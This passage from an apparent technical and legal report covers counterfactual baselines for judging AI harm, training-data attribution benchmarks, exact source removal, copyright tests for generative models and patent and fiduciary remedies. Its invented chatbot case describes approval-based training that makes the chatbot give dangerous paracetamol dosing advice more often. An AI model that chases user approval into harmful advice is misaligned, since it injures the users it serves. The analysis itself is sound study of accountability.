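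To compare the counterfactuals, Bae and colleagues trained five image networks on handwritten digits and removed 20 random examples, one at a time. These are the correlations between the formula's predictions and the measured changes in test error:

| Network | Retrained from the start | Training continued from the finished model | Proximal Bregman response function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple layered network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
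| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The results in the first column look very poor, but retraining is partly responsible. Removing an early example can have the same effect as changing the random seed, so much of what the retrained models showed was probably due to chance, which no formula could predict. A fairer test would average over many seeds for each removal. MAGIC avoids part of the problem by fixing the random choices, but it needs access to the whole training run.

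The formula also becomes less accurate as more examples are removed. When Bae and colleagues removed a larger share of the data, the linearization error rose sharply and the warm-start gap grew. This is a problem for legal uses, since most complaints concern a whole dataset. The formula is better suited to finding mislabelled or suspicious examples for an engineer to inspect. It is also close to the aim of approximate machine unlearning.

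### How well attribution methods do on benchmarks

Researchers have since produced versions of the formula that are more robust and need less computation, along with methods that compare the directions in which two examples push the weights. A strict test of such a method is to retrain on many random subsets of the data and correlate the method's predictions with the results. Khaddaj and colleagues did this for image classifiers with a method called TRAK. On a large collection of photographs, the correlation was about 0.21 when they calculated the scores on the full-size model and 0.19 when they used a model 1,000 times smaller. The smaller model did nearly as well, but both correlations were low, which they attributed to weak estimation methods and the randomness of training itself.

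Retraining language models hundreds of times would cost too much, so Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, test whether attribution methods succeed at practical jobs. In one, they hide fewer than 100 unsafe conversations among 10,000 harmless ones and ask each method to find them. A harder version adds safe refusals of unsafe requests, which resemble the unsafe examples. Another job is to find the training examples behind a fact. To stop methods from succeeding by matching words, Jiao and colleagues replace names in the training examples with false ones, such as Google for Microsoft. These are results for Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, where 1 is a perfect score:

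| Method | Unsafe examples | Unsafe examples, with safe refusals added | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EKFAC (approximates the influence function) | 0.609 | 0.334 | 0.485 |
| LESS (compares adjusted updates) | 0.695 | 0.481 | 0.573 |
| Grad-Sim (compares the directions of updates) | 0.686 | 0.510 | 0.584 |
| Rep-Sim (compares the model's internal representations) | 0.759 | 0.597 | 0.552 |
| WildGuard (a separate program that detects harmful text) | 0.827 | 0.817 | not tested |
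| BM25 (matches words) | not tested | not tested | 0.236 |

Attribution methods were best at tracing facts, though only slightly ahead of Rep-Sim, a simple similarity measure. They did poorly on the harder search for unsafe examples, often because they flagged the safe refusals. WildGuard did far better, even though it has no information about what the chatbot learned. The benchmark counts an unsafe conversation as a correct find whether or not removing it would change the model, so it is less informative about causes than it might seem.

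Jiao and colleagues retrained some models as a check. Removing the 30 examples that LESS ranked as most harmful made the resulting model safer, and removing the examples that attribution methods linked to a fact changed the model's answers about that fact. In a third task, choosing pretraining data, the methods that needed more computation had little advantage. After the longer of two training periods, a model trained on text chosen by Grad-Sim averaged 50.3% on seven tests, compared with 49.8% for random text and 50.6% for text chosen by a simple classifier of educational quality. Grad-Sim took about 11 times as much computation as choosing at random.

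These scores justify using attribution to decide which reference model to train, but not treating a high attribution score as proof that the model would have behaved differently without the example. An expert witness who relies on such a score should be able to show that the same method predicted how a similar model changed when it was retrained without a similar amount of data.

### Models built for exact removal

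A developer who expects questions about particular sources can build a model so that answering them doesn't require retraining. Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026), in *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?*, do this for image generators. They keep a pretrained base model fixed and train a separate component for each source, such as one artist's portfolio. Each component includes a LoRA (a small set of changes to the base model's weights) and a summary of the source's data. To generate an image, the model adds up the changes from the components that suit the prompt. To remove a source, the developer deletes its component and combines the rest again.

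Their definition of exactness is strict. Let S be the set of sources, B the sources to remove, p a prompt and n the random noise from which the image starts. Removal is counterfactually exact if

image from the altered model (p, n) = image from the model built without B (p, n)

for every choice of S, B, p and n, and for every set of random choices in training. Both sides use the same random choices. Many definitions of unlearning require only that the two models produce similar ranges of outputs, whereas this one requires the same image every time. Three conditions are enough to guarantee it:

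1. Everything the sources share, including the base model, the training settings and any constants, stays the same whichever sources the model includes.
2. Each component depends only on its own source's data, the shared settings, and random choices tied to that source.
3. The model generates images by a fixed rule that uses only the components of the sources it currently includes, and the order of the components makes no difference.

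The second condition implies that deleting B leaves the other components exactly as they would have been if B had never existed. The first implies that the shared parts are also unchanged, and the third implies that the image depends on nothing else.

### Why the selector matters

Training the components separately isn't enough, because the model also needs a way to weight them. A selector, a small program trained on all the sources, can set the weights by identifying which sources a prompt needs, but it learns to recognize each source partly by contrast with the others. If the developer deletes one artist's component and keeps the selector, the deleted artist's pictures still affect the weights of the remaining components. The true counterfactual would need a selector trained without those pictures.

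Murata and colleagues avoid this by having each component calculate its own relevance to the prompt from its own source's data. A fixed rule then turns the relevance scores into weights. For one part of a prompt,

weight of source g = r_g / (w₀ + sum of all sources' r)

where r_g is the relevance of source g and w₀ is a constant that leaves some room for the base model. Suppose w₀ is 1 and two artists have relevance scores of 3 and 1. Their weights are 3/5 and 1/5. Without the first artist, the second artist's weight rises to 1/2, exactly as it would in a model that had never included the first. The full method applies the rule to the whole prompt and to its separate words, so that a character's name and an artist's subject don't compete for the same weight.

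The method was tested on nine invented sources: four artists and five characters. On prompts that needed both a character and an artist's style, the best version produced both in 64% of images. A single LoRA trained on all the sources together did so in 21%, and giving every component equal weight, which also makes removal exact, did so in 0%. For each of seven ways of combining components, all 72 removals gave a result bit-for-bit identical to a model assembled separately from the remaining components. With a jointly trained selector, the weights differed from those of the true counterfactual in every image, even when the removed source was unrelated to the prompt.

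The removals also had the expected effects. After the researchers deleted a character's component, the character never appeared again, and deleting an unrelated source barely changed the image. When they added near-copies of two characters as extra sources, deleting either copy left the character in place, and only deleting both removed it. This is overdetermination, and detecting it here takes little compute because the developer can produce any of the 512 possible combinations of nine sources from the stored components without further training.

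### Sharded training, an older design

SISA, which Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues published in 2021, uses a similar idea for deletion requests. The developer divides the training data into shards and trains one component on each. To delete an example, the developer retrains only the component that used it. With 20 equal shards, that takes about a twentieth of the original training.

The two designs suit different deletion requests. SISA can delete a single record from anywhere in the data, but this requires some retraining. Murata and colleagues' method can delete a whole source without retraining, but removing one picture from a portfolio means rebuilding that artist's component. If a source's documents are spread across every SISA shard, the developer has to retrain all the shards, and SISA loses its advantage. Dividing the data by supplier would avoid this. The ensembles that Dai and Gifford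 used to study individual sources also need no retraining, but dropping every member trained on a source leaves a smaller ensemble than rebuilding it without that source would.

Murata and colleagues also checked whether published language models meet their conditions. In FlexOLMo, data owners train separate "expert" components on top of a shared public model, and a router selects which experts to use for each token. The basic design meets the conditions because each owner's part of the router depends only on that owner's data. The main released version does not, because its developers tuned the router again after combining the experts, using public text chosen to resemble each owner's data. Nobody has measured how much this extra tuning affects a removal.

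### What exact removal leaves out

The guarantee covers only sources that the developer kept separate from the beginning. It doesn't apply to existing models trained on everything at once, which include nearly all the models that people now complain about. Deleting an artist's component also leaves the base model unchanged, so if the artist's pictures were also in the base model's training data, their effect there remains. In the experiment, the base model without any components passed the test for an artist's style in 29% of images.

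Suppose the invented company had built its chatbot this way, with one component for the forum scrape and one for the vendor dataset. Deleting the forum component would give exactly the chatbot that the company would have built on the same base model without the scrape. But if the base model's training text also included copies of the forum's dosing posts, that chatbot might still recommend dangerous doses, and it would be wrong to conclude that the forum was harmless.

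The rule for combining components also affects the answer. When Murata and colleagues gave equal weight to two artists who both suited a prompt, the two received equal credit for the image on average. When they gave more weight to the more relevant artist, that artist received more credit, although the training data had not changed. A platform that pays artists by their measured contribution could therefore shift money between them by adjusting the rule. The platform should set the rule before anyone knows who will gain from it, and train the base model only on text or pictures whose owners are unlikely to ask for their removal.

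## What counts as harm, and compared with which model

To judge whether a chatbot's behaviour harmed a user, investigators have to know what caused the behaviour and also say how well off the user should have been. In the invented case, the approval reward raises the rate of harmful advice from 2% to 12%. But a user who ignores a dangerous answer isn't harmed, and a user who would have found and followed the same advice on the forum may be no worse off. The model investigators use to set the standard for harm can differ from the one they use to identify the cause.

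### Three accounts of harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, describe the counterfactual comparative account as the most widely accepted definition. On this account, an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. A rival account compares her with her own past, so that harm is a loss. The philosopher Matthew Hanser's version, for example, counts people as harmed when they lose some amount of a basic good. Another rival compares her with a normal level of well-being, or with the level she had a right to expect. The accounts disagree about some simple cases:

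| Case | Better off without the action? | Worse off than before? | Below the level they had a right to? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice keeps golf clubs that she might have given to Bob | Harm | No harm | No harm |
| A shop clerk withholds clubs that Bob has paid for | Harm | No harm | Harm |
| Alice steals Bob's clubs just before Eve would have | No harm | Harm | Harm |
| A chatbot helps many users and injures a few | 40 people harmed | 100 people harmed | 40 or 100 people harmed |

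The first two cases are omissions. Bob would have been happier with Alice's clubs, but most people would say she failed to benefit him rather than harmed him. The clerk does harm Bob by refusing, although Bob has no clubs before or after the refusal. The theft is a case of pre-emption. The counterfactual account wrongly implies that Alice did not harm Bob, because Eve would otherwise have stolen the clubs.

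Suppose that 300 of 10,000 people who ask a chatbot a medical question would injure themselves without it. With the chatbot, only 100 do. Forty of them follow a dangerous answer and would otherwise have been fine, while the other 60 ignore a safe answer and make a mistake they would have made anyway. The counterfactual account correctly counts the 40 as harmed by the chatbot, and it also counts 240 people as spared injury. If users are instead compared with how they were before, the chatbot harmed all 100, since they were all well when they asked, and it gets no credit for the 240, who are only as well as before. On the third account, the number harmed depends on whether users had a right only to safe answers or also to be talked out of their mistakes.

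The third account gives the most plausible answers overall, but only after somebody has decided what people have a right to. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) describe a hospital whose AI finds brain tumours more accurately than doctors do but misses one that surgeons could have removed, and the patient dies. The family compares the AI's result with what a human would probably have found, while the hospital compares it with its policy of using the most accurate system. They can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the hospital harmed the patient.

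### A default action

Richens and colleagues keep the counterfactual account but require investigators to name a default action, which is what the agent's action is compared with. It need not be "do nothing". In simplified notation,

harm = Σ P(y′) × max(0, U(ā, y′) − U(a, y))

Here a is the action, y is the actual outcome and ā is the default action. U is the person's utility, a number that measures how well off she is. The sum runs over every outcome y′ that the default action might have produced, and P(y′) is the probability of that outcome given everything that actually happened. Outcomes in which she would have been worse off count as zero, so they can't cancel out the harm.

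Suppose Bob's utility is 1 with golf clubs and 0 without. Alice had no duty to give him her clubs, so her default action is to keep them. She kept them, so the harm is max(0, 0 − 0) = 0. The clerk's default action is to hand over the clubs that Bob paid for, so withholding them causes a harm of max(0, 1 − 0) = 1.

Specifying a default action doesn't settle whether Alice harmed Bob by stealing his clubs, because Eve would have stolen them if Alice had not. Richens and colleagues therefore also define harm along chosen causal paths. If they hold fixed the fact that Eve didn't rob Bob, he keeps his clubs without Alice's theft, and the direct harm is 1. The total harm, which includes the effect on Eve, is 0. They don't think either figure is always the right one. Intuitively, someone who steals $1 from Bob harms him even if this prevents another thief from taking $2. But many people would say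 that someone who shoots a captive to spare him death by torture doesn't harm him, although the same equations describe both cases.

The formula also separates actions that have the same success rate. Richens and colleagues compare two treatments for a disease that half of patients survive without treatment:

| Treatment | Patients who survive | Saved by the treatment | Killed by the treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
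| None | 50% | – | – |
| Cures 60%, does nothing for the rest | 80% | 30% | 0% |
| Cures 80%, kills the rest | 80% | 40% | 10% |

In both treated rows, benefit minus harm is 30 percentage points, the same as the rise in survival. The paper proves that this equality always holds, so a developer who looks only at average outcomes can't tell the treatments apart. The 10% harm figure assumes that a fatal reaction is equally likely whether or not the patient would have recovered without treatment. Without that assumption, the survival rates are compatible with any harm from 0% to 20%.

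Reducing this kind of harm can require only a small loss of benefit. Using a statistical model of the antipsychotic aripiprazole, Richens and colleagues found that a dose somewhat below the most effective one would cut the expected harm by 90% and the average benefit by only 2%.

### A default utility

Beckers and colleagues use a default utility instead, a level of well-being below which harm becomes possible. An action harms a person if

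1. she ends up below the default utility, and
2. the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

"Caused" has the meaning Halpern gives it, so investigators may hold other facts fixed at their actual values, as they did in the quota case. The default depends on what people can expect. Keeping the golf clubs harms nobody if the would-be recipient had no reason to expect any, but it harms a caddy who has received a new set every season. Likewise, in the United States a waiter who gets no tip is worse off than he could expect, but in much of Europe he is not.

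Beckers and colleagues' main example is a self-driving car that will hit a stationary vehicle in eight seconds. Its driver, Bob, would need ten seconds to take over, so the car steers into a safety fence and injures him slightly. If the default is no injury, the car harmed him. But they also define "strict harm", which requires that the alternative would not have been worse. If the only alternative was to hit the vehicle, the car did not cause strict harm. Bob replies that he could have avoided both the vehicle and the fence if the car had warned him. If he is right, the car did cause strict harm. The verdict depends on which alternatives should count, as it does when a company and its accuser propose different reference models.

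The two definitions give different answers in several cases:

| Case | With a default action | With a default utility |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor follows the guidelines and a rare allergic reaction leaves the patient much worse | No harm if the default is to follow the guidelines | Harm |
| A thief robs someone, and a friend then replaces all the money | Direct harm | No harm if the default is the money the victim started with |
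| An officer doesn't try to save a drowning soldier, whom snipers would have shot either way | No harm | Harm |

Beckers and colleagues use the allergic reaction example to object to default actions. Richens and colleagues answer that zero harm means only that following the guidelines is no worse than the default, which is also following the guidelines. To measure the drug's own effect, the default should be "no treatment", and the drug then counts as harmful. This is a good answer, but it also shows how easily a company could clear itself by making its usual practice the default.

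Richens and colleagues give a counterexample in which one sniper will shoot a soldier if an officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. If we hold fixed the fact that the first sniper did not shoot, a rescue would have saved the soldier, so the officer's inaction counts as harm. But the soldier would have died even if the officer had attempted the rescue.

For judging AI models, a default action is more practical than a default utility, because investigators can use only the default action to identify which model to train or test. But setting a default utility requires people to state what the user had a right to expect, and that should guide the choice of default action.

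### One injury and four baselines

Suppose a user, Carla, asks the invented chatbot how much paracetamol she can take for back pain. She follows its answer and damages her liver. Her utility is 1 if she is healthy and 0 if she is injured, so the harm is the probability that she would have stayed healthy under the default. Investigators estimate these figures from her search history and from replays of the conversation:

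| Baseline | Chance of the same injury | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 70% | 0.30 |
| The previous version | 60% | 0.40 |
| A version built with due care | 5% | 0.95 |
| A rival's product | 20% | 0.80 |

Without a chatbot, Carla would probably have searched the web and found one of the forum's dosing posts. This baseline suits a regulator deciding whether people should have such chatbots at all. It is a poor standard for the company's conduct, because the worse the advice on the web is, the worse the chatbot's advice can be without counting as harmful.

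The previous version is the natural baseline for deciding whether to reverse an update. But comparing the two versions misses any fault they share, as with GPT-4o, and a company with a bad record would find this baseline easier to meet.

The version built with due care is the minimal correction and the right baseline for a claim that the company was careless. The rival's product is most useful as evidence of what due care could have achieved. It shouldn't be the standard, since Carla had no right to the best chatbot on the market, and a market full of dangerous chatbots would not excuse this one. Beckers and colleagues' definition is too favorable to claimants here. If the alternatives include using the rival's product, this chatbot counts as harming anyone the rival's would have kept from injury, even if both are far safer than no chatbot.

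### California's SB 53

SB 53, California's 2025 law on large AI developers, has its own baseline. Its definition of "catastrophic risk" includes, for example, a model's expert-level help in making a biological weapon, but excludes risks from information that the public could already get "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model" (bill text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model of the kind that chatbots run on.

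The clause sets a strict no-chatbot baseline because the comparison is with a world that has no foundation models. A developer therefore can't excuse its model by pointing out that a rival's model gives the same instructions. This depends on the last words of the clause. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) paraphrases them as "from another source", which would let the rival's model count. A committee analysis from the California State Assembly keeps the full wording.

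The clause is lenient in another respect, because it excludes information the public could get, even if a particular person would not have found it. Carla's case is far too small for this law, but the same wording would exclude the dosing advice because it was on a public forum, although there was a 30% chance that she would never have acted on it. The words "substantially similar form" limit this exclusion somewhat, since a model that assembles clear instructions from facts scattered across 40 papers has arguably produced something that was not available before.

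The exclusion also covers only information, so it would not apply to a model that carries out a cyberattack itself. It will become harder to apply as models write a larger share of the web's text. If someone posts a chatbot's instructions on a website, it is unclear whether the website is "a source other than a foundation model".

### Near access-freeness

US copyright law already relies on this kind of comparison. To prove copying, a claimant has to show that the defendant had access to the work and that the result is substantially similar to it. Two poets who independently write the same poem have not copied each other. Researchers have turned this idea into mathematical tests that use a model with no access to the work as the reference.

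Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, call their test near access-freeness. For each copyrighted work C, they choose a safe model, safe_C, trained without C. A model p passes with tolerance k if

log₂ [p(y | x) / safe_C(y | x)] ≤ k

for every work C, prompt x and output y. The probability that p produces something substantially similar to C is then at most 2ᵏ times the safe model's. If k is 10 and the safe model would reproduce a passage by chance one time in a billion, p reproduces it at most about one time in a million.

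The most direct safe model comes from leave-one-out retraining, but that requires a separate model for each work. Vyas and colleagues instead split the data into two halves and train a model on each, q₁ and q₂. If each work appears only once, one of the two models never had access to it. They then combine the two:

p(y | x) = min(q₁(y | x), q₂(y | x)) / Z

where Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose each model recites one memorized text half the time, a different text in each case, and otherwise they behave identically. Each text has probability 50% under one model and zero under the other, so the minimum is zero and the combined model never recites either. Everything else doubles in probability, which makes k equal to 1.

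The method fails if both halves of the data contain copies of the same work, because neither model is safe. Vyas and colleagues suggest removing duplicates or grouping related works before splitting the data. They also treat C as a single work rather than an artist's whole output, because copyright doesn't protect a style.

### Clean rooms

Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that a model can pass this test and still copy word for word. One problem is that k limits each answer separately, so a model can leak a tiny amount of its training data in every answer. A user who asks enough questions can then reconstruct all of the data, however small k is.

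The combining rule can also fail on a single prompt. Suppose q₁ always outputs a certain novel when someone describes its plot, and q₂ would output that novel one time in a trillion. The minimum of the two probabilities is one in a trillion for the novel and zero for everything else, so after rescaling, the combined model outputs the novel 100% of the time. The guarantee still holds, but only because k for this prompt is about 40, which is too large for the guarantee to give any protection.

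Cohen's alternative is named after clean-room design, in which engineers build a compatible product from a description without access to the original. For each copyrighted work c, the clean room is a hypothetical setting in which the same user works with a model trained on the dataset without c or anything derived from it. A user is β-blameless if, in this clean room, their chance of producing something substantially similar to c, or to any other work absent from the data, is at most β. Training is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user has at most a κ chance of copying with the real model. A user who pastes in a poem and asks for it back would copy in the clean room too, so the κ limit doesn't apply to them.

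Cohen proves that differentially private training meets this standard if no more than one item in the data derives from any copyrighted work. With ε and δ as the privacy tolerances and N as the number of copyrighted works that the data draw on,

κ = (e^ε × N + 1) × β + N × δ

is enough. With ε = 5, δ = 0 and 200,000 works, a user who accepts a 10% risk of copying needs a β of about 3 in a billion. Cohen guesses that a careful user could achieve something between one in a million and one in a billion, so the guarantee is barely usable at this size, and Cohen calls a suitable dataset for pretraining a large model "hopeless".

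Nobody can check whether a user was blameless, but Cohen derives a simpler rule: the provider pays if the copied work appears too often in the training data. Experts can establish that by examining the data, without training a reference model.

### Giving credit

Counterfactual credit attribution, which Roi Livni and colleagues proposed in 2024, allows a model to use a work as long as it gives credit. Cohen and Zhang (2026), in *Barriers to Counterfactual Credit Attribution for Autoregressive Models*, apply it to models that look up documents in a collection while answering. The model outputs a text and a list of credited documents. For each document s, they require that

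the texts the model writes when it does not credit s ≈ the texts it would write if s were not in the collection

where both sides are probability distributions. A model could meet this by crediting everything, so a useful one must also keep the list short.

Language models write one token at a time, so it would be convenient to check each token and then combine the credits. Cohen and Zhang show that this can fail completely, with a model that writes two letters and has one document to consult:

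| Text | With the document | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.5%, with credit | 0% |
| ab | 0.5%, no credit | 1% |
| ba | 99%, with credit | 99% |

Each letter passes. The document doesn't affect the first letter. After "a", whenever the model gives no credit, it writes "b", as it would without the document. After "b", it always gives credit. But "ab" is the only text without credit, so it makes up 100% of such texts, compared with 1% in the counterfactual.

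Adding credit to an existing model is also hard. Cohen and Zhang prove that, with δ = 0, an outside program that can only query the model and must not change what it writes can need a number of queries that grows exponentially with the length of the text. One of their constructions also casts doubt on the definition itself. In it, the document affects only the last symbol, and only after one particular string of all those possible, so its influence is practically zero for long texts. Yet the model may have to credit it half the time. They suggest that a positive δ, which allows for very rare events, might fix this, but leave the question open.

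A more practical approach is to train models to report what information they used. *Did the Model Use That? (2026)* measures how much each piece of supplied information influenced an answer, then fine-tunes the model to name the influential pieces. This offers no mathematical guarantee, but it doesn't require solving the composition problem first.

### Access is not the same as copying

All these tests compare a model with one trained without a particular work, but copyright protects only a work's expression, such as wording, not its facts or ideas. *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy? (2023)* argues that tests of this general kind are both too broad and too narrow. Suppose a newspaper is the only source for a minister's resignation. A model trained without the article wouldn't know about it, so the two models differ greatly, but reporting the fact copies nothing that copyright protects.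 Conversely, if a poem appears on 1,000 websites, removing the poet's own page from the training data barely changes the model, which can still recite the poem.

The similarity needed for infringement also varies between works. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) explains that US law protects a factual news report only against nearly exact copying, while a novel's characters and plot can have protection even when the wording changes. No single value of k fits both. The paper also warns that extracting a text from a model doesn't prove copying if the prompt supplied much of it, as when researchers obtained passages of *The Great Gatsby* by entering other passages from the book. Investigators can find out how much the prompt contributed by giving the same prompt to a safe model.

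In an article on copyright and generative AI, Katherine Lee, A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann make a sharper objection, which Cohen accepts. A defendant who copied a work can't escape liability by showing they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. If a model's output closely matches a work in its training data, the model had access to that work, regardless of what a hypothetical safe model would have done. Near access-freeness can make copying less likely, but it isn't a defence once copying has happened.

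Copyright law and SB 53 therefore treat availability elsewhere in opposite ways, and both can be right. SB 53 addresses the danger that a model adds, and a model adds little by repeating instructions already in every library. Copyright gives an author a right against each person who copies the work, however many others have also copied it.

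## Baselines for compensation and for taking away gains

When a court finds that a company has done wrong, the amount the company should pay depends on whether the court looks at the victim's position or the company's. Compensation aims to put the victim where they would have been without the wrong. Disgorgement takes away the company's gain regardless of how much the victim lost, so the victim may end up better off than if the wrong had not happened.

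Suppose a company makes a patented plastic without permission and earns a profit of $100 million. The patent's owner loses $5 million in sales and would have charged $8 million for a licence. The company could instead have sold the same customers an ordinary plastic for a profit of $60 million, or used its factory to make buckets for a profit of $90 million.

| Aim | Baseline | The company pays |
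|---|---|---|
| Compensation | The owner keeps its lost sales | $5 million |
| Compensation | The company buys a licence | $8 million |
| Disgorgement | The company makes buckets | $10 million |
| Disgorgement | The company makes ordinary plastic | $40 million |
| Disgorgement | The company earns nothing | $100 million |

If courts awarded only compensation, the company would have little reason to ask permission. It would pay $5 million, and only if caught, for something that raised its profit by at least $10 million. But disgorgement needs a baseline too. Whichever remedy the owner chooses, the company will probably argue that much the same thing would have happened lawfully.

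### When the harm would have happened anyway

Richard Wright, who proposed the NESS test, accepts this reply within strict limits. *The Grounds and Extent of Legal Responsibility* (Wright, 2003) describes a "no-worse-off" limitation, under which people who wrongfully caused a loss don't have to pay for it if it almost certainly would have happened anyway without anyone's wrongdoing.

This rule limits responsibility without changing what counts as a cause. If a railway carelessly starts one of two fires that merge and burn down a house, and lightning starts the other, the railway's fire is still a cause under NESS. But in Wright's view the railway owes nothing, because the owner would have lost the house even if everybody had behaved properly. If a careless camper started the second fire instead, the railway has to pay.

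Wright treats the limitation as a defence that the wrongdoer has to prove, and a mere probability isn't enough. In a 1927 Wisconsin case, the court said a railway could escape liability only by proving that the other fire had a natural origin.

The lawful alternative must also have led to the same loss. Suppose a badly built dam bursts and the flood destroys a house just before a fire started by lightning would have reached it. The dam's owner can use the defence if the house had no fire insurance, but has to pay if it was insured, because the flood deprived the householder of an insurance payment. Wright finds the same reasoning in an English case from 1506. A man moved a parson's corn into a barn to save it from trespassing cattle, and it perished there. The cattle's owner would have had to pay for anything they ate, so the move had left the parson worse off.

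The case for the limitation is that injury law protects people from other people's wrongs, not from bad luck in general. The third Restatement of Torts objects that a wrongdoer whose conduct was enough to cause the harm shouldn't escape liability because an innocent cause happened to be present. Wright replies that the decisions it cites are all consistent with the limitation. The objection also applies to the victim's luck, since without the limitation a householder whose house was about to be destroyed by lightning would be compensated only because a railway happened to destroy it first.

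For chatbots, the standard of proof may matter more than this disagreement. Suppose the invented company was careless in using the forum scrape but not the vendor dataset, and a user followed a dangerous answer. Models trained with and without the scrape both give harmful advice 12% of the time, but that doesn't show that this user would have received equally dangerous advice anyway. To show that, the company would need to replay the conversation with models trained without the scrape and get equally dangerous advice almost every time.

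### Taking away a patent infringer's profits

In *Nova Chemicals Corp. v. Dow Chemical Co* (2022), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld, by eight votes to one, an order that took away a wrongdoer's gain. Dow had a patent on thin, strong plastics for products such as rubbish bags and food wrapping, and its competitor Nova sold plastics that infringed it. Dow chose disgorgement, which Canadian patent law calls an "accounting of profits", and a lower court ordered Nova to pay about C$644 million.

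Justice Rowe, writing for the majority, set out three steps:

1. Calculate the infringer's actual profit on the product.
2. Look for a "non-infringing option", meaning a product that helps to separate the profit due to the invention from the rest.
3. If there is one, subtract the profit that the infringer could have made with it.

The first step uses actual revenue and costs. Nova made its own ethylene, the main ingredient, for less than the market price, and could deduct only that lower cost.

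Two cases about farmers show how the other steps work. Percy Schmeiser grew canola containing Monsanto's patented gene, which lets the crop survive a weedkiller. He never sprayed the weedkiller, so he earned the same as he would have from ordinary canola, and in 2004 the court awarded Monsanto none of his profit. Other farmers planted patented soybeans and did spray them. The courts had evidence that farmers who did this earned 18% more than those who grew ordinary soybeans, and ordered the defendants to hand over 18% of their profits.

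Nova argued that without the infringement it would have used its factory to make stiff plastics for pails and crates, and that what it owed Dow should be reduced by the profit it would have earned on them. The trial judge had found that Nova would have worked hard to fill the factory with other products, but the majority refused the deduction. Nova had conceded at trial that there was no non-infringing option, and its customers had bought the infringing plastics only for their patented features. Profits on pails would also reflect Nova's factory much more than the value of Dow's invention.

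The majority also worried about incentives. In an example from the hearing, a drug company earns $1 million a year from painkillers, then switches production to a patented cancer drug and earns $2 million. Under Nova's rule it would hand over only $1 million if caught. If there is an even chance that nobody finds out, infringing earns $1.5 million on average, compared with $1 million for staying honest. If the court takes the whole $2 million, infringing earns $1 million on average, the same as staying honest. Justice Rowe called Nova's rule a form of "business insurance for infringers", and added that it would favour large companies, which have more alternative products to point to.

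### Justice Côté's dissent

Justice Côté thought that disgorgement should put the infringer where it would have been had it not infringed. The infringer would have to prove that it could and would have followed some lawful alternative. If it succeeded, the court would subtract the profit that alternative would have earned, even if the alternative was a product for entirely different customers.

She explained why substitutes matter more for compensation than for taking away gains. Suppose an infringer sells 100 patented widgets, and the patent's owner would have made all 100 sales if the infringer hadn't competed. If the infringer would have sold 25 unpatented widgets to the same customers, the owner has lost only 75 sales. If it would have made buckets instead, the owner has lost all 100. But profits from buckets count as much as profits from widgets when measuring the infringer's gain, so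 it shouldn't matter who would have bought the alternative product.

The two approaches give very different results for the invented plastics company, which earned $100 million by infringing and could have earned $60 million from a true substitute or $90 million from buckets:

| Situation | Majority | Justice Côté |
|---|---|---|
| A substitute exists, but the company would have made buckets | $40 million | $10 million |
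| No substitute exists, and the company would have made buckets | $100 million | $10 million |
| A substitute exists, but the company could not have made it or anything else | $40 million | $100 million |

The majority's figures don't follow automatically, because Justice Rowe said that a non-infringing option doesn't have to be a strict market substitute. The option does have to help isolate the invention's contribution, which buckets don't do.

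The last row resembles the case of one of the soybean farmers, who couldn't find ordinary seeds locally. The majority would still compare his profit with the profit on ordinary soybeans. Justice Côté objected that this lets infringers keep money they could not have earned lawfully, which is a kind of insurance too. She also noted Nova's claim that the majority's approach had inflated the award by more than C$300 million.

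A post on a patent law blog, Comparative Patent Remedies' *Nova v. Dow* (2022), sides with her on the ground that the aim is to stop the defendant from profiting from the infringement. Her approach does seem to be a better measure of what Nova gained by infringing. It is less convincing as a deterrent, because an infringer that has to return only to its lawful position ends up no worse off for having infringed. She relied on other remedies for deterrence, such as punitive damages and injunctions (court orders to stop).

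All nine judges agreed that Nova should also hand over "springboard profits", which it earned after the patent expired because infringing had given it an early start in the market. Justice Côté pointed out that these profits come from the infringement and not from the value of the invention, so the majority was using her baseline for profits after the patent expired and its own for profits before.

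### Profits that a fiduciary would have made anyway

The rules are stricter for fiduciaries, people such as trustees and company directors who owe someone else their loyalty. The UK Supreme Court's *Rukhadze and others (Appellants) v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another (Respondents)* (2025) concerns men who held senior positions in a business that recovered assets for the family of a dead billionaire. They secretly prepared to take over the work, resigned, and did it themselves. The trial judge ordered them to pay $134 million, which was their net profit of about $179 million minus a 25% allowance for their work and skill.

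They appealed, arguing that they should owe only the profits they would not have made without breaching their duty. *Causation and the fiduciary 'No Profit' rule* (Wilde, 2025) describes two versions of this argument. The first was that they could have resigned before doing anything disloyal and then won the same work, so they should owe nothing. The fallback was that they should owe only half, because the trial judge had found that without any breach the two sides would probably have agreed to split the profits equally.

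All seven judges rejected the appeal. Lord Briggs, with whom three others agreed, gave deterrence as the main reason. Fiduciaries are constantly tempted to put themselves first, and the certainty of losing the profit is what mainly discourages them. A case note, *Accounting for Profits* (2025), adds that the rule encourages fiduciaries to disclose their plans and ask for consent, which matters because a fiduciary often knows far more than the person they serve.

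The judges disagreed about why the rule takes this form:

- Lord Briggs thought that handing over such profits is part of a fiduciary's duty from the start, like paying a debt, so there is no need to ask what would have happened without a breach. It is enough that the profit came from the fiduciary position.
- Lord Leggatt thought that the law already contains a but-for test, and that the defendants failed it, because they would not have made these profits without exploiting an opportunity that belonged to the business.
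- Lord Burrows saw the payment as a remedy for a wrong, but one that ignores profits the defendant might have made lawfully.
- Lady Rose thought that any change should come from Parliament, which had recently put the existing rules for directors into legislation.

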